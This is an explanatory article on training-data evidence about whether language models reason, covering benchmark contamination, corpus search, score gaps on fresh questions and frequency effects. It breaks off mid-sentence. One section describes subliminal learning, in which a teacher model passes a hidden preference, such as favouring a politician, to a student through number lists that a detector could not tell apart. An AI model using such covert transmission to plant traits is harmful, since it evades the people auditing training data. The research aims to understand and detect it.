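# What training data can show about whether language models reason

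## The dispute over reasoning and the four kinds of training data evidence

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers disagree about whether such a model solves problems in mathematics, logic or planning by applying general methods it has learned or by recalling and blending passages from its training text. A model that applies general methods should cope with problems nobody has written about, while one that relies on recalled passages should do worse as problems become less like its training text. Both sides therefore cite the training data as evidence.

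As of late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove, and agents built on language models have transformed software engineering. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The skeptics the magazine interviewed accept such results but dispute the usual account of how the models reach them.

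### Training, and why tests leak into it

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model works through terabytes of web pages, books and other text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behavior) so that the token that really followed becomes more probable. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of these probabilities:

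P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the likelihood of the three together is their product, 0.01. Pretraining adjusts the model to maximize the likelihood of the corpus. Much of the evidence about memory also relies on likelihood, since researchers ask whether a document in the corpus made a later answer more likely.

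Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, typically instructions paired with good replies. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of reinforcement learning behind "reasoning models" such as DeepSeek's R1. The model receives a question, writes a long stretch of intermediate text (its "chain of thought") and then gives an answer. A separate program checks the answer, and the model's parameters are updated to make sequences that ended correctly more probable and the others less probable. The checker can be, for example, a compiler, a unit test or a proof checker (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), and it usually ignores the intermediate text. A model trained this way has learned partly from its own output, which is not in any public corpus, so even a perfect search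 of the web text would cover only part of its training.

Machine learning researchers used to tell memory from generalization by training on one portion of their data and testing on the rest. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, who studied two Cohere models, write that this no longer works for large language models. A corpus that covers much of the web also includes benchmark files, old exams and forum threads that discuss the solutions. The presence of test questions, or their equivalents, in training data is usually called contamination. Outsiders often cannot check for it. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) noted that OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, and warned of datasets too large to document after the fact.

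Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares the problem to a notorious job interview question, why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who were asked it perhaps had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied the question banks.

### The retrieval view and the procedure view

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, date the split over machine understanding to the arrival of large language models. Until then, AI researchers broadly agreed that no machine understood the data it processed in the way people do. In a 2022 survey of 480 natural language processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

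High scores did not settle the dispute, because a model can earn them by exploiting superficial cues in a test. Mitchell and Krakauer's review gives the example of BERT, an early language model. BERT came close to human performance on a test that gives an argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. Researchers then discovered that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right choice. When they altered the dataset to remove those cues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer call this shortcut learning, and they suspect that much larger models can exploit correlations too subtle for people to notice.

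On the retrieval view, models answer by recalling and blending stored material close to the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher in AI planning at Arizona State University, gave this view its best-known name, "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored, a language model on his account reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so it mixes its sources and is not guaranteed to reproduce even a complete answer it has seen. His main evidence in 2024 came from planning puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking problems, and its performance collapsed when his group disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that does not hinder ordinary planning software.

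Developers have long since replaced the models that got those scores, but Kambhampati still holds his hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that reasoning models are "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the intermediate text in a model's context makes it more likely to continue with text that resembles reasoning, much as a person mumbles to jog their memory. Training on problems with checkable answers gives models more and more solution steps to imitate.

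Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, usually appears on the same side, but her argument is different. She says that a language pairs forms with meanings, while the training data contain only forms, so a system that learns from them has no access to meaning, however fluent it becomes. This argument led Bender, Gebru and colleagues to coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she repeated that such models get only form as input. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she proposes, as an alternative to claims of reasoning, that the system models the distribution of word forms and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning.

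According to the procedure view, models learn general methods from data and apply them to cases they have not seen. Ruis and colleagues give the clearest statement of this view based on training data. They had expected instead to find models relying on documents that contained the answers to individual steps. They estimated how 5 million stretches of pretraining text affected the models' answers, and concluded that the models' approach looks like "a generalisable strategy synthesising procedural knowledge from many documents". Procedural knowledge here means text that shows how to solve a kind of problem, by formula, code or worked example, without giving the answer asked for. They tested only simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and found no evidence that a model carries what it learned about one kind of problem over to a similar kind.

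Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes much further. He told Quanta Magazine, in a discussion of the unit distance proof, that the model reasons "like a human would". Ruis and colleagues do not claim this, and nothing in their study supports it.

### Three meanings of "genuinely reasons"

People disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "reasoning" means. They use the word in at least three senses, so it helps to name each one.

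The weakest meaning of "reasoning" is **novelty**, where the model had not stored the answer. It is also the easiest to test, at least for anyone who can search the training corpus.

**Generality** means that the model's method works across a whole class of problems, including instances unlike the ones in training. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) similarly defines understanding a domain as being able to answer its questions satisfactorily. Most domains have too many questions to ask them all, so a tester can only ask a sample and attach a level of confidence to the result.

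On the **process** view, a model reasons if the computation inside it is of the right kind, though opinions differ on which kind that is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats reasoning as computation in several steps that adapts to the problem, and argues that a count of correct answers does not capture it. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, starts from dictionary-like definitions of reasoning as logical, systematic thinking. He argues that language models fail to meet them because training rewards matching the statistics of text and does not enforce logical consistency. Some people require consciousness, and *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) attributes part of the dispute over machine understanding to a failure to distinguish them from those who do not.

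A model can satisfy one meaning of "reasoning" without satisfying another. BERT chose correctly on test items whose answers it had not stored, which satisfies novelty, but it relied on "not" as a cue and failed when that cue was removed. Conversely, the sum 17 + 25 surely appears in any web corpus, but a model that has learned to add may still add the numbers instead of remembering the total.

Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which they trained small models on mazes, each paired with the step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm solving it. For some models, they swapped the records so that a maze came with the steps for a different maze. Accuracy was high when all the records were correct or all were swapped, and dipped only when the training set mixed the two. Evidently, a model can find correct paths without meaningful intermediate text. This is strong evidence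 against reading a chain of thought as a transcript of the reasoning, at least in small models of this type, but it does not show what the network computes internally while it writes the text.

Once the different meanings of "reasoning" are separated, much of the argument does not address the position it is meant to refute. The influence results of Ruis and colleagues are evidence against the view that models retrieve the answers to particular steps from particular documents. Kambhampati's argument does not depend on that view. He describes a model that has absorbed many examples of solution steps and combines them, and such a model would draw on documents full of worked solutions. In 2024 he asked for "principled reasoning", in which a solver can establish from first principles that a hunch is correct. Ruis and colleagues do not claim that their models can do this, and they describe the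 models' reasoning as less robust than a trained mathematician's.

New proofs of open problems are excellent evidence of novelty, but Bender's objection is about process. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. No theorem could refute that position, which does not depend on finding contamination. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) rejects the definition itself, arguing that imitating the steps by which people think a problem through can produce new information and therefore counts as reasoning. Someone who accepts this argument could agree with Højer about every experimental result and still disagree about whether models reason.

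### Four traces and a rule for weighing them

A training data trace is any evidence that links a model's output to the model's training data. Most of the debate over whether language models reason relies on four kinds of trace.

- A corpus match is a passage in the training data that contains the test question, its answer or a close equivalent.
- A score gap is the difference between a model's results on a published test and its results on fresh or altered questions of the same type.
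- Counterfactual memorization measures how much better models do on a text, on average, when that text was in their training set than when it was not.
- An influence score estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had more or less weight in training.

Corpus matches and counterfactual memorization are mainly evidence about novelty. Score gaps are also evidence about generality, because a method that works for a whole class of problems should still work when names or numbers change. Influence scores indicate what sort of text a model learned from, which is indirect evidence about generality. None of the four directly measures the model's computation, so using them to draw conclusions about process requires further assumptions.

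It is tempting to count a finding for a view whenever the view can explain it. The better test is comparative. A finding favors one view only to the extent that it was more probable on that view than on its rival:

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | procedure view) ÷ P(finding | retrieval view)

Suppose a study reports that documents with worked solutions influence a model's answers more than documents containing the answers do. This result is likely if the procedure view is right, say with probability 0.8. It is also fairly likely on Kambhampati's version of the retrieval view, say with probability 0.6. (Both numbers are invented.) A reader who began with even odds should now favor the procedure view by 4 to 3, which raises its probability from 50% to about 57%. If the result had a probability of only 0.1 on the retrieval view, the odds would be 8 to 1.

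The opposite result, with documents containing answers ranked highest, would have been stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.2 under the procedure view and 0.4 under the other view, so it would have shifted even odds to 2 to 1 against the procedure view. Three findings at 4 to 3 multiply to about 2.4 to 1 only if they are independent given each view. Three analyses of the same model and corpus are not independent, so repeated findings add less evidence than that figure suggests.

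The rule also means that evidence can do little to support a vague view. If "approximate retrieval" covers any blending of anything in the corpus, it makes almost every result fairly probable, so almost no result can count heavily for or against it. The procedure view becomes just as hard to test when its defenders add that models memorize some answers and work out others. That addition is very likely true, so it makes sense to ask about particular models and kinds of problem before asking about language models in general.

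A corpus match, such as a benchmark question found with its solution in a model's training data, is weak evidence on its own about whether the model reasons. The text would be there whether the model recalled the solution or worked it out, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Matches begin to distinguish recall from reasoning when researchers compare many questions and check whether the model does worse on those with no match in the corpus.

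## Searching the training corpus for the question and its answer

The simplest way to find out whether a question is new to a model is to search for it in the model's training data. Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers work mainly with open models whose developers publish it, especially the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The results may not apply to the larger private corpora.

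### Exact matches, embeddings and judges

Exact matching finds training passages that share a sequence of words with a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo models, searching 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response. The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Positions followed by the same words are next to each other in the list, so a lookup takes a few dozen steps instead of trillions. For each position in the response, the program finds where the text from that point on would belong in the list. One of the two entries next to that place has the longest match. The program then discards matches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those that are long and made of uncommon words, and shows the documents they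 come from.

One of the tool's showcase examples is a correct answer to a combinatorics problem from the 2024 AIME, an American high school competition. A line of the working, which calculates the 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the data from the later stages of training. But anyone who needed that number would write much the same line, so the match does little to show whether the model recalled the line or did the calculation. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

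Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in pieces of code and using OLMoTrace to look for the originals. Each new name interrupted the matching sequence. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked.

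Embedding search copes better with rewording. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a training text and a test item is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Two texts can score high because they share a topic, even if solving one doesn't help with the other. Researchers often add a step in which a language model reads each high-scoring pair and judges whether the training text poses the same problem as the test item.

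### Duplicates in the data of Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embeddings and a judge to search Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve them is enough to solve the test item. The researchers embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test item, a Gemini model judged up to 100 close matches from each of five datasets, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs that the first model had flagged.

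The search found semantic duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of beginner's Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. It found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries to solve.

One MBPP pair shows how loosely a test item and a training item can be related. The test task is to find the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any unbroken stretch of a binary string. The training task is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so one procedure solves both. It goes through the list keeping a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and records the highest total reached. For the string 10010001, the running totals are 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, so the answer is 4.

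A student who had learned this procedure from the training item and then saw how to recode the 0s and 1s would get credit for reasoning. Pairs like this one are common. Among the confirmed CodeForces pairs, 63% had different problem statements and shared only the algorithm, while 15% were near-verbatim restatements and 10% were paraphrases in the same language. For MBPP, 43% shared only the algorithm. Such pairs show that the model had seen the method before, as both the retrieval view and the procedure view predict, but not that it had seen the answer.

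Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they checked only close matches and the judge missed some true duplicates. But false duplicates also matter, because one is enough to count an item as contaminated. On MBPP, the judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs in a validation sample as duplicates. If an item had 100 unrelated candidates and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false duplicate would be 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or 99%. The recheck should remove many of these errors, but the MBPP result hardly depends on the recheck, since the closest match was already a duplicate for 90% of items.

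For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate in only 28% of cases, so the 76% figure depends on matches further down the list. The judge wrongly accepted none of 46 CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or only loosely related, but that sample is too small to rule out a 1% error rate. At that rate, checking 100 candidates per problem would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. The CodeForces figure is therefore less certain than it looks, while the MBPP figure is solid.

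Developers try to remove test items from their data, usually by deleting any text that shares a long enough run of words or characters with one. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published filters of several developers to their confirmed pairs. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and no filter removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. These rates are low partly because the study's definition of a duplicate includes texts that share an algorithm but not wording, and a filter that looks for shared wording cannot detect those. Deleting every text that teaches a useful algorithm would also make the model worse.

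The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids in which the solver deduces facts such as who lives in which house. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark, and has since fixed the error. The model scored 18% after the first stage of fine-tuning, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last rise to the copies, which is plausible, though reinforcement learning may also have made the model better at puzzles in general. The larger rise came from the second stage of fine-tuning, and they found no copies in the data for that stage.

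### What happens when a model trains on duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested it on that half ("seen"), on the other half ("unseen") and on a control benchmark from a related field. They use the term "shallow generalization" for improvement that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

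The table gives accuracy in percent. The controls are TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (Python problems) for MBPP. Where the study made several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table shows the mildest: new stories with the same logic for MuSR, and paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
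|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 (all items) | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 (all items) | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 (all items) | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
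| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. A model that had only memorized the culprits would have improved more on the seen half, so this model must have learned something about solving this kind of mystery. It is less clear that duplicates contributed, because the training items for the unseen half were only other mysteries of the same type.

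The study does include a comparison meant to separate duplication from similarity. Fine-tuning on the corpus texts closest to MuSR items left accuracy almost unchanged. However, the cosine similarity of those texts peaked at only around 0.4, and nothing in the searched data resembled a MuSR problem. Training on new mysteries with different underlying logic would be a better comparison.

The controls are weak too, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so a modest improvement in detective work might not show up in its score. ARC-Challenge has little to do with logic grids. HumanEval is the only control that closely resembles its benchmark, MBPP, and the semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval by nearly 12 points, more than on MBPP itself. By the study's own definition, that is not shallow generalization. The standard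 errors on these coding tests are between 3 and 4 points, so the 7-point gain on unseen MBPP items could easily be noise, and the gain on HumanEval is only somewhat less likely to be.

Semantic duplicates gave almost no benefit on ZebraLogic. Paraphrasing the puzzles or shuffling their clues changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, and doing both while also replacing the categories (for example, colors with shapes) lowered it to 28%. Exact copies helped, but many of the "unseen" puzzles had already been in the model's reinforcement learning data.

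A further experiment mixed semantic duplicates of test items into ordinary fine-tuning data at what the study calls a natural rate, 4 per 10,000 training texts for each item. This rate comes from MBPP, a set of beginner's programming exercises, where about 40% of sampled matches in the top 0.1% of similarity to an item were duplicates (0.4 × 0.001). At this rate, duplicates of 125 MuSR items made up 5% of a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on unseen mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than in runs without duplicates, for Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean run got worse between the fifth pass and the tenth. Calling the rate "natural" is generous, since it was estimated from MBPP and the search had found no duplicates of MuSR.

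The Qwen runs show the clearest contrast between remembering answers and improving with practice. With four exact copies of each seen item in the training mix, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 99% of the seen mysteries and 66% of the unseen ones. With four semantic duplicates instead, it answered 74% of the seen and 69% of the unseen. Exact copies led the model to recall the answer to that question, while varied versions mostly improved its performance on the whole type of question.

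This is good evidence that a benchmark score can overstate how general a model's ability is. It does not show that the model retrieves answers, and the equal gains on seen and unseen mysteries are evidence against this. Spiesberger and colleagues likewise describe benchmark gains as confounded, not illusory. Their duplicates came at the end of training, where a text may have more effect than it would among trillions of others. Experiments that insert test items during pretraining are therefore a better guide to ordinary contamination.

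### Does accuracy depend on how often the terms occur?

Researchers can also count how often the terms in a question, such as its numbers, occur in the corpus. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, whichever is more common in its training data. Comparing a model's accuracy with these counts is therefore evidence about whether it has learned a general method.

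Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted numbers in the Pile, the public corpus used to train the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They summarized the effect as a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the 10% of items with the most frequent terms − accuracy on the 10% with the least frequent terms

When the prompt included two worked examples, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right, with a gap of 78 points, and 88% of additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the training data. A small gap does not prove much, because a model that gets nearly everything right cannot have a large one. After sixteen examples, GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly, with no gap, but the task only requires adding a zero. Razeghi and colleagues therefore treat the absence of a gap as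 perhaps necessary for a claim of reasoning, but not sufficient.

They make no causal claim and say that they may not have eliminated every confounder. Difficulty is an obvious one. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 for anybody. People show frequency effects too. They recognize common words faster than rare ones, and most are quicker with 5 × 5 than with 7 × 8, but nobody concludes from this that they cannot multiply. A gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers is fairly probable whether or not the model reasons, so it is weaker evidence against reasoning than its size suggests.

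One solution is to compare tasks that differ in frequency but not in difficulty. Ciphers that shift every letter along the alphabet work well for this, because someone who understands the method can shift by two places as easily as by thirteen, but the thirteen-place version ("rot-13") is much more common online. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) discuss rot-13, among other tasks, in *Embers of Autoregression*. They trace the strengths and weaknesses of language models to next-word prediction, the training text and the network's design. Still, they found it remarkable that systems built to predict words could decode rot-13 at all.

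*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored models' written reasoning for signs of memorization. The average score was higher on rare versions of a task than on ordinary ones. Reasoning that led to correct answers scored higher than reasoning that led to wrong ones on ordinary versions (0.392 against 0.356), but lower on rare versions (0.443 against 0.468). This would be expected if models rely on familiar patterns that mislead them when the task is unusual. But the differences are small, and models might also turn to memorized text because they are already failing at a hard problem, so the memorization could be a result of the failure.

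The best test is to change the frequencies. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch and gave them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each stage of training, they fitted a statistical model to predict the choice from which name had occurred more often so far, which came first in the question, and which country was larger. At first the models picked the more frequent name. Later they favored the name in a particular position, and finally, given enough examples of the task, they picked the right answer.

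Natural text mentions a few countries very often and most of them rarely. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country was mentioned, the frequency phase weakened and the right answers came sooner. This is causal evidence, but evening out the mentions meant choosing different documents, which also changed the topics.

The study also addresses the objection about difficulty, since difficulty cannot explain why a model systematically prefers the wrong answer. Asking which country is smaller requires the same two facts as asking which is larger, but the more frequent name is usually wrong. At the earliest public checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 "smaller" versions.

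On the question about countries' areas, the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never stopped choosing answers by position. The models with 13 and 32 billion parameters did, and learned to choose according to the true areas. The small models trained from scratch remained somewhat more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name, even after they had learned the task. A frequency effect in a finished model can therefore be left over from an early shortcut, and does not show that the model lacks a better method.

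### What a match proves, and what a failed search proves

A match proves that the model was exposed to the text, but not that it used it. About half of the ZebraLogic test was in the reinforcement learning data, yet the model scored 32.9%. Even if every correct answer was to a copied puzzle, the model got about a third of the copied puzzles wrong.

A training corpus can contain a test question without its correct answer. Spiesberger and colleagues list a CodeForces problem about two players who take turns eating cakes as an exact match. The problem appears in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data with a program meant to solve it, but the program never counts the first player's opening cake, so it wrongly returns 0 when there is only one cake. A model that recalled this program exactly would fail the test item.

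Difficulty also complicates comparisons between items that have a match in the training corpus and items that don't. Easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have a duplicate in the corpus, so a model that relied only on reasoning would still do better on the matched problems. Researchers have to compare problems of equal difficulty before they can attribute the difference to memory.

A failed search shows only that one method found nothing in the part of the data it covered. Suppose a test item has 10 duplicates in the pretraining corpus and researchers sample 1% of the texts at random. The chance that the sample misses all 10 is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 100 duplicates, it is still 37%. The duplicates may also be in another natural language or programming language, as some in Olmo 3's data were. And if a model blends many sources, as Kambhampati thinks, none of them needs to resemble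 the question closely, so even a perfect search that found nothing would rule out only recall of a stored answer.

### Training text that transmits a trait it does not mention

All these methods rely on a recognizable connection between the model's answer and the texts that affect it. Research on subliminal learning shows that this connection can be missing. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing improperly formatted responses, they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the lists. For several animals, the student then named the teacher's favorite as its own more often than a student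 trained on lists from an ordinary teacher did.

The effect could be very large for politicians. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the ordinary student. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of number list apart, but it scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. But the student named some animals less often, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect.

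Part of the signal seems to be a slight excess of certain numbers, detectable only across thousands of lists. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. In small Pythia models, the new lists still transmitted 40–92% of the teacher's preference. In OLMo models they transmitted only 5–36%, so something else must matter there.

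Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the model's own parameters. In their tests, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also generally vanished when the opening instructions in the test differed from those used in training. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a Pythia model after fine-tuning all its parameters, so the effect does not require LoRA. They also detected it between models with different starting points, training data and designs, but it was usually much weaker, typically a few percentage points or less even in the runs that showed it most clearly. The effect is therefore real but fragile, and strongest when teacher and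 student are the same model.

These experiments concern preferences, and the students trained only on the teacher's lists. The results give no reason to think that the solution to a mathematics problem could pass from one model to another through random numbers. But they make it risky to infer that a document had no effect on a model because no reader could see a connection, especially now that developers train on large amounts of text written by other models.

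## Scores on fresh and altered questions

Researchers can look for signs of memorization without seeing a model's training data by comparing its scores on new questions and similar published ones. If the model does worse on the new questions, they usually conclude that it had memorized some of the published ones. The comparison provides evidence about novelty and, when the new questions vary enough, about generality.

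### Why the new questions must be equally hard

Three things can produce a score gap:

accuracy on published questions − accuracy on new questions = advantage from exposure + difference in difficulty + chance

A five-point drop in a model's score from old questions to new ones is evidence of memorization only if the new questions are no harder and both tests are long enough that chance would rarely produce a drop that large.

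Exposure can also raise a score without producing a gap. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on murder mysteries, it improved about as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones. Score gaps can reveal recall of particular questions, but not this benefit of practice on a type of question.

### Newly written questions

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. To find out how many models had memorized it, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). The writers matched the number of solution steps in the original problems, and the researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too.

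Three checks suggested that the two sets were about equally hard. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets, though such weak models solve few of these problems.

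The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right, so it cannot have relied mainly on stored answers. It could still have blended solutions to similar problems, as Kambhampati thinks models do, since GSM8K includes 7,473 published training problems of the same type.

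Memorization explains only part of the gaps. Models with larger gaps tended to give the text of GSM8K a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer can also create a gap without contamination by choosing the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark.

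By June 2024, the top models scored over 95% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for a gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. The GSM1k results are therefore evidence about the models of that time.

### Questions newer than the model

Another approach is to test the model on questions published after its training data were collected. The AIME competition has new questions every year, but only 30 across its two papers, and some years are harder than others.

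Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show that a 30-question exam can settle little about memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a single run on each exam, the model got 4 questions right on the 2024 AIME and 5 on the 2025 AIME, which suggests no memorization. Averaged over 16 attempts per question, it scored 18.3% on the 2024 exam and 6.9% on the 2025 exam, which suggests a lot of memorization. Either difference could come from which questions each exam happened to contain.

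A program can also generate any number of new questions. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) did this for 44 kinds of algorithmic task, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, and tested 101 models. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27%. These scores are evidence about generality, because hardly any of the answers can have been in a training corpus. But they can't show how much a model has memorized elsewhere, because there is no published set of equal difficulty for comparison. The scores also depend on the setup, since GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by about 17% without tools. These models have since been replaced by stronger ones.

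### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

In 2025, several research groups reported that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct. Shao and colleagues, who reported one of these results, suggested that the training brought out reasoning habits the model already had, such as writing code. The same rewards produced little improvement in Meta's Llama 3.1.

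Much of the evidence came from MATH-500, a set of 500 published mathematics problems, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the test was at fault. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it could continue the text word for word. One problem asks for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the text before 2²⁴, a Qwen2.5 model correctly supplied the rest and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama completed the text as a different problem.

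The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly. LiveMathBench is a set of problems from May 2025.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This matched comparison runs the same test on text the model may have seen and on similar text it could not have seen. Qwen2.5 completed more than half of the old problems and none of the new ones. If mathematics problems were simply predictable, it would have completed some of the new ones too. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is about as clear as evidence of contamination gets without access to the corpus. The model had evidently also seen parts of the 2024 AIME exam, which its AIME scores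 alone could not establish.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiments on problems that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers up to 100, along with their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps to evaluate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and kept 300 for testing, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems. Since an exact match with a long decimal is rare, the reward gave partial credit for an answer a close to the true value b:

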